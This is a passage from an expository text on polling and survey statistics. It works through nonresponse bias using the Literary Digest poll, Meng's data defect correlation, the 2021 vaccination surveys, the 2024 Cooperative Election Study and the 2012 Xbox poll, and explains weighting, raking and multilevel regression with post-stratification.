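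The weighting moves ten states from Landon to Roosevelt, including California and New York. Roosevelt wins 276 of the 531 electoral votes, ten more than he needed. The popular vote is about even, so the weighting removes only about a third of the error in his share. *The Xbox before its time* presents the reanalysis as a lesson in how adjustment can improve a flawed sample. That seems fair for predicting the winner, but readers of the weighted poll would have expected one of the closest elections in American history.

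The weights correct the balance between 1932 Republicans and 1932 Democrats, but not for who replied within each group. Suppose that 85 of every 100 people who voted for Roosevelt in 1932 still supported him and 15 had switched to Landon. If the loyal voters replied at 18 percent and the defectors at 31 percent, roughly Lusinchi's rates for the two camps, defectors would make up 23 percent of the replies from this group instead of 15. Multiplying every reply by 1.20 doesn't change that share. Modern pollsters can weight on many more characteristics, but the same problem remains within each group.

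Chance and colleagues tried a simpler correction, subtracting the previous poll's errors state by state. The corrected poll still showed Landon winning, because the 1932 poll had almost no average error. The magazine had overestimated the Republican share in every state in 1928, as it would again in 1936, but the good result in 1932 made this bias hard to see. The response rate would not have revealed the problem either, since it rose from 15 percent in 1932 to 24 percent in 1936.

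### What the returns alone could establish

All these repairs depend on assumptions about the people who didn't reply. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to work out what we can conclude from data without assuming anything about the missing part.

Let f be the share of invited people who answer, and q the share of those answers that favour a candidate. Let u be the candidate's support among the people who did not answer. Support among everyone invited is then

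fq + (1 − f)u

The organiser knows f and q but not u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to each extreme gives Manski's worst-case bounds:

fq ≤ support among all those invited ≤ fq + 1 − f

Landon received 1,293,669 votes from the ten million ballots mailed, so his fq is 12.9 percent. About 76.2 percent of the ballots never came back, so his support on the mailing list was somewhere between 12.9 and 89.1 percent, and Roosevelt's was between 9.7 and 85.9 percent. Even if every returned ballot had been for Landon, his lower bound would have been only 24 percent. With 54 percent of the replies, he would have needed a response rate of about 93 percent to be sure of a majority on the list.

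The interval covers only the people on the list. About 45.6 million people voted in the election. Judging from the returns alone, and assuming that everyone who returned a Digest ballot voted as they had said they would, Landon's share of that vote could have been anywhere from 2.8 to 97.6 percent.

The width of the interval is always 1 − f, so mailing twenty million ballots at the same response rate would not have narrowed it. Only an assumption about u can do that. People who read the returns as a forecast were in effect assuming that nonrespondents supported Landon at the same 54 percent as respondents. Landon kept a majority on the list only if u was above (0.5 − 0.129)/0.762, or 48.7 percent. A gap of little more than 5 points between respondents and nonrespondents was therefore enough to remove his majority. Lusinchi's estimate of the gap, counting only the two main candidates, is 18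 points.

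## Very large American surveys checked against known totals, 2016 to 2024

Researchers can compare an election poll with the official vote count, and a survey on COVID-19 vaccination with health agencies' count of vaccine doses. These totals let them calculate how strongly taking part in a survey was related to the answer, which Manski's worst-case bounds leave unknown. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives the formula.

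### The error as a product of three terms

In a population of N people, n answer a survey. For each person, let Y be 1 if they hold a certain preference and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if they answer the survey and 0 if not. If avg( ) is the average over the whole population, the share who hold the preference is avg(Y), and the fraction who answer is f = avg(R) = n/N.

The product RY is 1 only for people who both take part and hold the preference. The share in favour among the participants is therefore avg(RY)/f, and the survey's error is

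error = avg(RY)/f − avg(Y) = ( avg(RY) − avg(R)·avg(Y) ) / f

The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation, ρ, times their two standard deviations. R is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). If σ is the standard deviation of Y, then

error = ρ · √(f(1 − f)) · σ / f = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive when people who hold the preference are more likely to take part. The middle term shrinks as the survey covers more of the population and reaches zero when everyone answers. The last term, σ, is 0.5 when the population is evenly split and smaller otherwise. The equation is algebra, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully.

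In an earlier example, 12 percent of supporters and 8 percent of opponents in an evenly split population replied, and the result was off by 10 points. Here f is 0.1 and the middle term is 3, so ρ is 0.1/(3 × 0.5), or 0.067. If the reply rates had been 1.2 and 0.8 percent, the error would still have been 10 points, but ρ would have been only 0.020.

A correlation that looks tiny can therefore reflect a serious skew when few people take part. In an evenly split population, ρ reaches its maximum of √(f/(1 − f)) when only supporters answer. For a survey of 1 percent of the population, that maximum is about 0.1.

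### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally large error on average. A random sample of m people has a typical squared error of σ²/m, if m is small compared with the population. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

σ²/m = ρ² · ((1 − f)/f) · σ²

and σ cancels, leaving

m = ( f/(1 − f) ) · ( 1/ρ² )

If half of a population takes part and ρ is 0.05, m is 400. Half of the American electorate in 2016 was about 115 million people.

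In a random sample, the correlation ρ is typically about 1/√N, which is small enough to cancel the effect of the population's size. Self-selection does not guarantee a correlation this small. If ρ stays fixed as the population grows, the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grows in proportion to √N. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations.

Covering a large share of the population does help. Meng compares a 1 percent survey with a 60 percent response rate to a self-reported dataset covering 80 percent of the population. If both have the same correlation, the larger dataset's error is about 26 times smaller. At 50 percent coverage the advantage falls to a factor of 13, and a somewhat worse correlation could eliminate it.

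### The 2016 presidential election

In the last weeks before the 2016 election, news organisations reported as many as 50 polls in a single day. Meng guessed that all the polls combined might have reached 1 percent of eligible voters (f = 0.01), or about 2.3 million people, and assumed a correlation (ρ) of −0.005 between answering a poll and supporting Donald Trump. The effective sample size is f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ², or 1/99 × 40,000, which is about 400.

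The usual formula would give 2.3 million respondents a margin of error of 0.06 points, while 400 random voters have a margin of about 5 points. A very small difference in response rates is enough to make the larger sample only as accurate as the smaller one. In an even race, response rates of 0.95 percent among Trump's supporters and 1.05 percent among everyone else would put Trump at 47.5 percent in the pooled polls.

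The value of −0.005 came from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people, most of them members of volunteer panels run by YouGov and other polling firms. According to public voter files, 35,829 of them had voted. Meng compared these voters' unweighted answers with the official result in each state and in Washington DC, then solved the equation for ρ. The values for Hillary Clinton's supporters were scattered around zero, but those for Trump's supporters were nearly all negative and centred close to −0.005. The values for one candidate were not the exact negatives of the other's because some respondents were undecided or preferred other candidates.

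Conventional 95 percent confidence intervals contained Clinton's true share in 26 of the 51 contests. They contained Trump's in only three, Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, all with low vote totals. The estimates of Trump's share were off by more standard errors in larger states, roughly in line with the Law of Large Populations. Errors in the estimates of Clinton's share had no clear relation to the size of the state.

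The figure of 400 rests on the questionable assumption that the survey's correlation of −0.005 would also hold in the imagined pool of 1 percent. The survey's confirmed voters were about one in 3,800 of the Americans who voted, and at that sampling rate the correlation means an error of about 15 points, compared with 2.5 points in the larger pool. Using the same correlation for both therefore assumes that the skew would become much milder if pollsters reached a far larger share of voters. If the ratio between the two camps' response rates stayed the same instead, the error would remain about 15 points. Published polls also use weights, which Meng left out to measure the skew in the raw answers. The example shows how much information a small correlation can destroy, but it doesn't measure how accurate the 2016 polls were.

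### Three surveys of vaccination

A stricter test came in 2021, when three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Carnegie Mellon University ran the Delphi-Facebook survey with Facebook, the Census Bureau ran the Household Pulse, and the news site Axios ran a poll with the polling firm Ipsos. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys' results from January to May with official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

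| | Delphi-Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Recruitment | Invitations to a random sample of active Facebook users | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | Standing panel, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses |
| Weighting | Age, gender, state and other attributes | Age, sex, education, race, state, household size | Age, gender, education, race, region, urban or rural area, income, and party in some waves |
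| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

The CDC's benchmark was a count of first doses reported by state and local offices. Because some reports arrive late, Bradley and colleagues used the figures as revised on 26 May and repeated the analysis assuming these were still 5 percent too high or too low. Across that range, the Facebook survey's error was between 14 and 20 percentage points and Household Pulse's was between 11 and 17. The benchmark would have to be off by much more than 5 percent to explain either survey's error.

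The Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10 in April. By the same measure, Household Pulse had lost more than 99 percent of its sample in May, when its 14-point error was typical of a random sample of about a dozen people. The smallest survey did far better, with 95 percent intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Its small size does not explain its success, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure.

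The Facebook survey's error came partly from underrepresenting less educated people, who were less likely to be vaccinated. Only 21 percent of its weighted sample had no schooling beyond high school, compared with 39 percent of adults. Household Pulse weighted on education and race but still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points. It could not weight on political party, which was related to vaccination, because census agencies are not allowed to ask about it.

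Bradley and colleagues also took one Axios-Ipsos wave from March and reweighted it using only age and gender, the main variables in the Facebook survey's weighting. The overestimate grew from 1 point to 2, while the Facebook survey was then off by 11 points. Most of the difference between the two surveys must therefore have arisen before weighting, in who took part or how they answered. One difference is that Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. These people were just 21 of the 995 respondents, but leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point.

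### The reply from the Facebook survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, replied to an earlier draft of the paper, which had put their survey's effective sample size at 20. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect sudden local rises in symptoms. They argued that a fixed or slowly changing bias does little harm to comparisons between places or dates.

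One such comparison ranks states by vaccination rate. In late March the survey put only about two thirds of pairs of states in the right order, when tossing a coin would get half. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that few people were eligible for a vaccine then, so the states differed little and were hard to rank. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to match even this poor result. By early May the survey had about nine in ten pairs right. No random sample of 20 people could rank 50 states at all, so an effective sample size applies only to the quantity it was calculated for.

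They also objected to using ρ as an index of a survey's quality, because it can rise while people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their model, the population consists of two equal groups. People in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated as people in the first, and a quarter as likely to respond. When 20 percent of the first group is vaccinated, the true rate is 15 percent and the survey estimate is 18. When 80 percent of the first group is vaccinated, the true rate is 60 percent and the survey estimate is 72. The error grows from 3 points to 12 and ρ nearly triples, with no change in anyone's chance of responding. Bradley and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility, but their critics thought it deserved more weight.

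A third objection is that calculating ρ from the gap between a survey and a benchmark attributes the entire gap to selection, when false answers may cause some of it. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to be vaccinated. The calculation would then give a large correlation, even though the error came entirely from the answers. The surveys also worded their questions differently. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer, so unvaccinated people could truthfully say yes if a relative or friend had been vaccinated. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer the difference in wording only as a possible explanation, and nobody had tested the two wordings on the same population. It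 can't explain the shortage of people without college education, which is visible in the sample itself.

### Testing the comparisons

The survey also ran in other countries. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) checked its Indian and American results against official figures to see which kinds of estimate were accurate. The table gives the median effective sample sizes.

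| Quantity estimated | India, 25,000 responses a week | United States, 250,000 responses a week |
|---|---|---|
| Share vaccinated | 2 | 15 |
| Change from one week to the next | 1,922 | 10,113 |
| Gap between women and men | Not tested | 1,999 |

These results largely support the survey's designers. Errors in consecutive weeks are similar, so subtracting one week's estimate from the next removes most of the error. But the survey still overstated the rise in uptake by about a fifth, as the two-group model predicts. Between February and mid-May, official American uptake rose from 15.6 to 61.9 percent, while the survey's estimates rose from 20.7 to 76.9 percent. The survey also showed a typical gap between women and men of 5 points, compared with 7 in the official figures.

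This is only somewhat reassuring about votes, because the winner depends on how much support each option has at one moment, which is the kind of estimate that failed.

The Indian results also show that comparing correlations across surveys can mislead. The median ρ was 0.0040 in India and 0.0079 in the United States, and Yang and colleagues conclude that selection bias was worse in the United States. But the Indian survey was off by 37 points on average, and the American one by 12. If everyone answered truthfully, vaccinated people took part at about 4.7 times the rate of unvaccinated people in India, and 1.6 times in the United States. The Indian correlation was smaller because the survey reached a much smaller share of the population. The participation ratio, which earlier sections used to find when a skew changes a winner, seems a better measure of skew here.

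India also had a telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week, with a probability-based design and weights for education, income and rural residence. It overestimated vaccination by an average of 14 percentage points, and its median effective sample size was 9. Starting with a random sample evidently did not prevent errors from nonresponse or false answers.

### The 2024 presidential election

The survey Meng used in 2016, now called the Cooperative Election Study, interviewed 60,000 adults around the 2024 election. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated Meng's analysis to see whether the skew against Trump's supporters had persisted.

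The study's organisers build its sample by matching. They draw an adult at random from a large census survey, then find the volunteer in YouGov's panel who most resembles that person in age, race and other characteristics. Repeating this produces a group that looks like the adult population. After the election, they also calculate weights, partly from the result. Chooi left these weights out because they would have hidden the error faced by anyone reading the survey before the vote.

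| | Average ρ for Trump | Average ρ for Kamala Harris |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, all respondents | −0.0044 | Close to 0 |
| 2024, adjusted for turnout | −0.0030 | +0.0013 |
| 2016, confirmed voters | −0.0045 | – |

The unweighted sample underestimated Trump in every state. The row for all respondents is hard to interpret because 13.2 percent of them chose another candidate, were unsure or did not plan to vote, which lowers both main candidates' shares. Keeping only likely or confirmed voters, to adjust for turnout, gives a fairer comparison with 2016. Among these voters, the skew was in the same direction as in 2016 and about two thirds as large. There was less sign of improvement in percentage points, with a typical state error of 12 points among confirmed voters and 13 among all respondents.

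Matching the sample on demographics had clearly not matched it on political preference. Undecided respondents can't explain the shortfall, because Chooi counted all 2,999 people who answered "I'm not sure" as Trump voters and still found too little support for Trump in every state. Chooi attributes the shortfall to nonresponse, assuming that people answered honestly and few changed their minds before voting.

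Large state samples were worth hardly more than small ones, and sometimes less. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth as much as a random sample of 19 voters, the 4,035 in California as much as 13, and the 88 in Wyoming as much as 17. The figures range from 12 in Vermont to 27 in West Virginia. They all use the same average correlation, about 0.0044, so they differ only because the survey reached a different share of each state's voters, and they don't measure differences in how people in each state behaved.

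Because the skew persisted, information from 2016 could have improved the forecast. Chooi put the average correlation from 2016 and estimates of 2024 turnout into Meng's equation, then subtracted the resulting error from each state's poll. This calculation used only information available before election day, and it reduced the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. Such a correction works only if the skew repeats, which it did not between the *Literary Digest* polls of 1932 and 1936. Chooi warns that the average correlation could shift in future elections, especially if the study changes how it recruits.

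### What only a true total can reveal

As with the participation ratio, nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the sample contains no nonparticipants for comparison. An organiser therefore needs other information about the population to calculate the error and remove it.

Some warning signs are visible without a benchmark. Comparing a sample with a census will show whether it has too few people without a college degree. Disagreement between surveys is another sign. In late March 2021, the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness to be vaccinated were on average 8.5 points below Household Pulse's, so at least one survey was wrong, but the gap doesn't show which one, or whether both were.

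Agreement between surveys is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In the draft that Reinhart and Tibshirani answered, the two large surveys' rankings of the states in March matched each other better than either matched the official ranking. Without the CDC's figures, an analyst could easily have taken each survey as confirmation of the other.

Checking a survey against a known total for one question also doesn't establish its accuracy on another. Health agencies had counts of vaccine doses but not of Americans who were reluctant to be vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues argue that a survey known to be skewed on vaccination can't be presumed representative in general, so anyone who uses it for another purpose needs separate grounds for trusting it. That seems right, though the size of its errors on other questions remains unknown. Yang and colleagues used official vaccination figures to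 adjust the Facebook survey's estimates of reluctance, and the effective sample size appeared to rise from 13 to about 7,900. They had no true total for reluctance, however, so they took their benchmark from a model based on the Axios-Ipsos survey, which had done well on a related question. The improvement therefore means closer agreement with that benchmark.

### An illustration for the whole world

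Suppose 1.3 million people vote online, and the result is meant to express the will of all 8.3 billion people alive. The number of voters matches a study based on the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars, but the correlations below are invented. The middle term of Meng's equation, √((1 − f)/f), is about 80. If humanity is evenly split, σ is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.001 gives an error of 0.001 × 80 × 0.5, or 4 points. The effective sample size is then about 160.

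| Assumed ρ | Error | Supporters' participation rate relative to opponents' | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.4 points | 1.02 | 15,700 |
| 0.001 | 4 points | 1.17 | 160 |
| 0.005 | 20 points | 2.33 | 6 |

With 1.3 million random voters, the margin of error would be 0.09 points. The 4-point error would arise if about 17 in every 100,000 supporters voted, compared with 14 in every 100,000 opponents.

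Doubling the number of voters would reduce that error from 4 points to 2.8 if the correlation stayed at 0.001, but would leave it at 4 if supporters kept voting at 1.17 times the rate of opponents. The organisers could not tell which had happened, because there is no official count of the world's preferences.

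## The Xbox poll of 2012 and correction by weighting

Organisers who know how their voters differ from the population can try to correct the result by weighting, or counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. In 1936, weighting by past vote could have changed the *Literary Digest* forecast from a Landon win to a narrow Roosevelt win. Weighting worked much better for the 2012 Xbox poll, although its sample looked even less like the electorate.

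### Interviews on a game console

For the last 45 days of the 2012 American presidential campaign, the researcher David Rothschild ran a daily poll on Xbox Live, the online service for Microsoft's game console. Users received no invitation but could find the poll on the service's home page and answer it once a day. It always asked how they would vote if the election were that day. On their first visit they also gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political outlook and 2008 vote.

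In *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) tested whether statistical adjustment could turn the Xbox poll's answers into an accurate forecast. They had 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people, most of them young men.

| | Xbox respondents | Electorate (2012 exit poll) |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 93% | 47% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 65% | 19% |

Barack Obama won the election with 52 percent of the two-party vote. The raw Xbox answers suggested a landslide for his opponent, Mitt Romney. After correction, the estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Across the 50 states and Washington DC, the median error was 1.8 points and the mean error was 2.5. Wang and colleagues then used polls from three earlier elections to convert these estimates into a forecast. The forecast gave Obama an 88 percent chance of winning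 and a median of 312 electoral votes, compared with the 332 he won.

Sharad Goel, a member of the team, concedes in *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* (2013) that they analysed the answers after the election, so the results were not strictly forecasts. They used population figures from 2008, which a pollster could have had at the time, but they chose their model after they knew who had won.

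### Post-stratification

The simplest way to weight a sample is post-stratification. The organisers sort respondents into groups, called cells, whose shares of the population they know. They then give each respondent a weight equal to the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

In the swimming-pool election, western residents were 40 percent of the adults but 57.1 percent of the voters, so each western ballot gets a weight of 40/57.1, or 0.7. Everyone else was 60 percent of the adults but 42.9 percent of the voters, so each of their ballots gets a weight of 60/42.9, or 1.4.

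| Residents | Votes | Weight | Weighted votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 320 | 0.7 | 224 | 40% |
| East | 140 | 1.4 | 196 | 35% |
| Centre | 100 | 1.4 | 140 | 25% |

Site B now beats site A by 336 votes to 224, the same 60 to 40 split as among all the town's adults. The Borda scores also return to their true values.

Unequal weights have a cost, because the result depends more on a smaller number of people. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance. For n respondents with weights w, the usual approximation is

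design effect = n · Σw² / (Σw)²

In the town, Σw is 560 and Σw² is 320 × 0.49 + 240 × 1.96, or 627.2. The design effect is therefore 1.12, which means that weighting raises the variance by 12 percent. The 560 ballots give the same precision as 560/1.12, or 500, equally weighted ones. This rule of thumb ignores any gain in precision when the cells differ in their answers.

A more lopsided sample loses far more precision when weighted. Weighting the Xbox respondents by sex alone would give each man a weight of 0.51 and each woman 7.6, for a design effect of about 4.2. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people with the same imbalance would be only as precise as a random sample of about 235. The Xbox sample was large enough that it would still be as precise as a random sample of more than 80,000.

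The 500 ballots and the 80,000 respondents are effective sample sizes in Leslie Kish's older sense rather than Meng's. In *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) point out that Kish's measure covers only the variance that weighting adds and ignores any bias that remains. A pollster who reports it may still have a badly wrong estimate.

### Raking

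Post-stratification by sex and age together requires knowing how many people are in every combination, such as women over 50. When organisers know only the separate totals for each characteristic, they can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one characteristic's totals, then the next, and repeats until all of them fit.

Suppose a town has equal numbers of men and women, and half its people are under 50. A poll gets 100 replies, 70 from men and 60 from people under 50.

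| | Replies | After matching sex | After then matching age | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 50 | 35.7 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| Men 50 and over | 20 | 14.3 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Women under 50 | 10 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 15.5 |
| Women 50 and over | 20 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 34.5 |

Matching age slightly upsets the balance of the sexes, so the procedure has to be repeated. The final weights match the town's totals for age and for sex, but they may not match its share of each combination of the two. If each of the four groups is really a quarter of the town, men under 50 and women over 50 still get too much weight.

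In *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues raked the Xbox answers, weighting them to match the 2008 electorate on age, sex, race, education, party and past vote. The landslide for Romney disappeared, but the raked estimates consistently put Obama's support higher than the average of traditional polls did. Raking can also make estimates unstable, because the few respondents from a group that is rare in the sample get very large weights.

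### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Wang and colleagues wanted to divide respondents into cells by all eight characteristics at once. Two sexes, four races, four age groups, four levels of education, 51 states (counting Washington DC), three party groups, three political outlooks and three kinds of 2008 vote make 176,256 cells. With 345,858 respondents, that is about two per cell, and because so few were women, many cells must have been empty. Averaging the answers is useless in a cell with so few people and impossible in an empty one.

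Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, solves this in two steps. First, a regression model estimates support in each cell from the characteristics that define it. Wang and colleagues used one model to predict whether a respondent backed either main candidate, and a second to predict whether those who did backed Obama. If p is Obama's support in a cell, the second model has the form

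ln( p/(1 − p) ) = baseline + slope × (Obama's 2008 share in the state) + state + education + sex + age + race + party + outlook + 2008 vote

Each word after the slope term stands for the cell's adjustment for that characteristic. A cell of Hispanic women under 30 in Ohio gets the same state adjustment as every other Ohio cell and the same age adjustment as every other cell of people under 30. Its estimate therefore uses answers from thousands of people who share some of its characteristics, even if nobody in the sample shares all of them.

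The model is "multilevel" because it treats the adjustments for a characteristic, such as the 51 for state, as draws from a common normal distribution centred on zero. The effect is to pull poorly measured adjustments towards zero. For a state with n respondents, the estimate is roughly

( n × the state's own average + k × the model's prediction without the state ) / (n + k)

where k is the variance of individual answers divided by the variance between states. If states differ by about 5 points once the other characteristics are in the model, k is 0.25/0.0025, or 100. Suppose Obama has 70 percent in a state where the other characteristics predict 50. With 25 respondents the estimate is 54 percent, and with 2,500 it is 69 percent. The model largely discounts a surprising result from a handful of people and accepts the same result from a large group.

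The second step is ordinary post-stratification. If cell j contains N_j voters and the model puts support there at ŷ_j, the estimate for the electorate is

Σ N_j ŷ_j / Σ N_j

Summing only the cells for one state, or for women, gives an estimate for that group. Wang and colleagues took the cell sizes from the 2008 exit polls, which had interviewed 101,638 people. The main census survey was unsuitable because it does not record party.

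The method did well even for groups that hardly used the Xbox. Among women aged 65 and over, it estimated Obama's support at 49.5 percent, compared with 48.5 in the 2012 exit poll. But many of the group estimates seem less accurate than the national one, which was off by 0.6 points. Obama's support was about 7 points higher than in the exit poll among white moderates, and 3 points higher among both white men and white women. Unless the exit poll was wrong, some errors must have cancelled out in the national total.

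### The condition behind every method

All of these methods use the people in a cell who took part to represent those who didn't. They therefore require that participants and nonparticipants in each cell have the same preferences on average, or equivalently, that supporters and opponents in the cell take part at the same rate. Participation rates can differ between cells because the weights correct for those differences. MRP also requires a model that describes the cells accurately.

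*Non-probability samples*, part of the online social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives two versions of the condition. If everyone in a cell is equally likely to take part, weighting will correct the answers to every question. To correct the answers to one particular question, it is enough that taking part is unrelated to that answer within each cell. Even the weaker condition can fail, as it does when surveys ask about volunteering: people who do volunteer work are more likely to agree to a survey, so the estimate is too high even after weighting.

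Dividing the population more finely makes the condition more plausible only if the new characteristics are related to both participation and preference. The Xbox poll is a good test of this. Obama led in most polls before the first presidential debate, on 3 October 2012, and Romney briefly moved ahead afterwards. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) studied 83,283 Xbox users who had joined before the debate. When they adjusted only for sex, race, age, education and state, they found much the same swing as other pollsters, with Obama losing six points in four days and falling behind.

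Most of the change was in who answered the poll. For about two weeks after the debate, Democrats were less likely to take it than Republicans of the same sex, age, race, education and state. Adding party, political outlook and 2008 vote to the model reduced Obama's drop to between 2 and 3 points and left him ahead throughout. Users had given all three before the debate, so the debate could not have changed those answers.

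Two other findings support this reading. Among users who answered in both the week before and the week after, the adjusted estimates show only 0.5 percent of the electorate switching from Obama to Romney. The RAND American Life Panel, which paid its members and had a response rate of about 80 percent, never showed Obama below 51 percent, while Pew Research, with a response rate under 10 percent, showed his support falling from 55 to 48 percent. Gelman later reported strong evidence of the same kind of bias in 2016 polls. Pollsters had weighted by demographics but still treated a change in their samples as a change in public opinion.

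### When weighting enlarges the error

If every cell already has its correct share of the sample, weighting changes nothing, however skewed the answers within the cells are. This happened in the car-park vote, where the sample matched the town on age and sex but the result was still off by 16 points. Weighting can also make a result worse. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults votes online on whether to pay for a night bus. 40 percent of older adults vote, whether or not they support the bus. Among younger adults, 12 percent of supporters vote, compared with 4 percent of opponents.

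| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| In favour, among adults | 250 (50%) | 200 (40%) | 450 (45%) |
| Votes | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| In favour, among votes | 30 (75%) | 80 (40%) | 110 (45.8%) |
| Weight | 3 | 0.6 | |
| In favour, weighted | 90 of 120 | 48 of 120 | 138 of 240 (57.5%) |

The raw result is off by less than a point because two errors nearly cancel out. Too few younger people voted, which lowers support for the bus, but those who did vote were keener on it than younger people in general. Weighting by age corrects only the first error, and it triples the influence of the 40 younger voters, who are the least representative of their age group. The total error grows to 12.5 points, and the bus wins a vote it should have lost.

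In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) examined a Norwegian survey about work during the 2020 COVID-19 lockdown. Statistics Norway had invited a random sample of adults and linked it to government records, so the researchers knew the employment outcomes even of people who never replied. These differed substantially from the outcomes of people who took part. Adjusting for many recorded characteristics barely reduced the difference, and some widely used weighting methods increased it.

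### Why elections are an easy case

In the Xbox poll, party and past vote strongly predicted respondents' answers, and exit polls had recorded how both were distributed across the electorate. Few surveys of values have comparable data. A survey on whether a society should put freedom before equality could ask respondents about age, sex and education, but there is no official count of an earlier vote on that question to weight them by. Party may be a partial substitute in one country, but it is hardly usable across many, since parties differ between countries and some countries have no competitive elections.

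*Non-probability samples* calls elections perhaps one of the easiest settings for weighting. Pollsters have studied them for almost a century and regularly find out whether they were right. The textbook still says to expect adjusted estimates to be better than raw ones. That is a sensible default, but the night bus example shows that it doesn't always hold. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023) lists the Xbox poll in its training slides as "One that Worked", and says comparisons between random and self-selected samples have had mixed results.

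Newer methods depend on the same condition. Kawano and colleagues sort most of them into three families. Inverse probability weighting estimates each person's chance of taking part and weights people by one divided by that chance. The estimate often comes from comparing the self-selected sample with a random sample that has data on the same characteristics. Superpopulation methods, including MRP, predict the answers of the whole population from a model of the participants' answers. Doubly robust methods do both and need only one of the two models to be right. But each model can use only recorded characteristics. If the organisers know only people's ages, and keen supporters of a night bus are more likely to vote than others of the same age, both models will be wrong.

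Dutz and colleagues also tried methods designed to handle selection on unrecorded characteristics, and checked the results against the government records. Some methods gave ranges that contained the true value but were too wide to be of much use. Others gave ranges or single estimates that missed it, in some cases by a long way and despite seeming to assume little.

### Looking for skew without a known total

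An organiser without an official count can test for skew if the survey is designed to do so. Dutz and colleagues propose offering different payments for taking part to randomly chosen groups. Because the groups start out alike, their average answers should be the same if taking part is unrelated to the answer. If a higher payment brings in more people and the average answer changes, there is skew.

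For example, suppose that 30 percent of those offered a small payment reply, and 60 percent of them favour a proposal. Of those offered a larger payment, 50 percent reply and 54 percent are in favour. If everyone who would reply for the small payment would also reply for the larger one, support among the extra 20 percent is

(0.50 × 54 − 0.30 × 60) / 0.20 = 45 percent

People who were harder to persuade to take part liked the proposal less. This trend does not show what the half who refused even the larger payment thought, and it is risky to assume that they follow it.

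In Norway, average answers did differ substantially between payment groups, even after adjustment for recorded characteristics. Higher payments raised the response rate but increased the bias, because the extra participants were even less like the nonparticipants than those who replied for less money. Reminder emails changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and turned it down from people who never saw it. The employment outcomes of these two groups differed from the participants' in opposite directions. A model that treated the groups separately produced narrower ranges that were closer to the truth.

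Those results also complicate the practice of following up people who don't reply at first. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses the difference between early and late respondents to estimate the answers of those who never respond. This method needs only a record of when each person answered. But people who answer after a reminder may resemble those who overlooked the invitation more than those who refused it. J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty, used to advise researchers that pursuing a subsample more intensively and giving it extra weight would reduce bias. It changed its guidance after the Norwegian study.

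Another approach is to run a small random survey alongside the large self-selected one and compare the results. With 1,000 random respondents, the standard error is 1.6 points, so a 4-point skew in the large poll would produce a statistically significant difference about seven times in ten. The comparison will mislead unless the small survey has little nonresponse bias.

Having paid for both samples, the organisers may want to combine them. Let v be the variance of the small survey's estimate and b the typical size of the large poll's skew, in an unknown direction. If the large poll has negligible random error, the most accurate average of the two gives the large poll a share of

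v / (v + b²)

If the random poll has 1,000 respondents and the large poll has a typical skew of 4 points, the large poll's weight in the combined estimate is 0.00025/(0.00025 + 0.0016), or 14 percent. The large poll then adds as much information as about 156 more random respondents, even if a million people answered it.

Nandram and Rao (2023), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference When Integrating a Non-probability Sample and a Probability Sample*, develop a more elaborate version of this idea. They use one sample to form a starting estimate, discount it so that it can't dominate the other, and then update it with the second sample. In a test on body mass index, combining the samples improved on the small random sample alone. The test was fairly easy, however, because their "self-selected" sample was part of a national health survey, taken from six Californian counties, with the survey weights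 removed.

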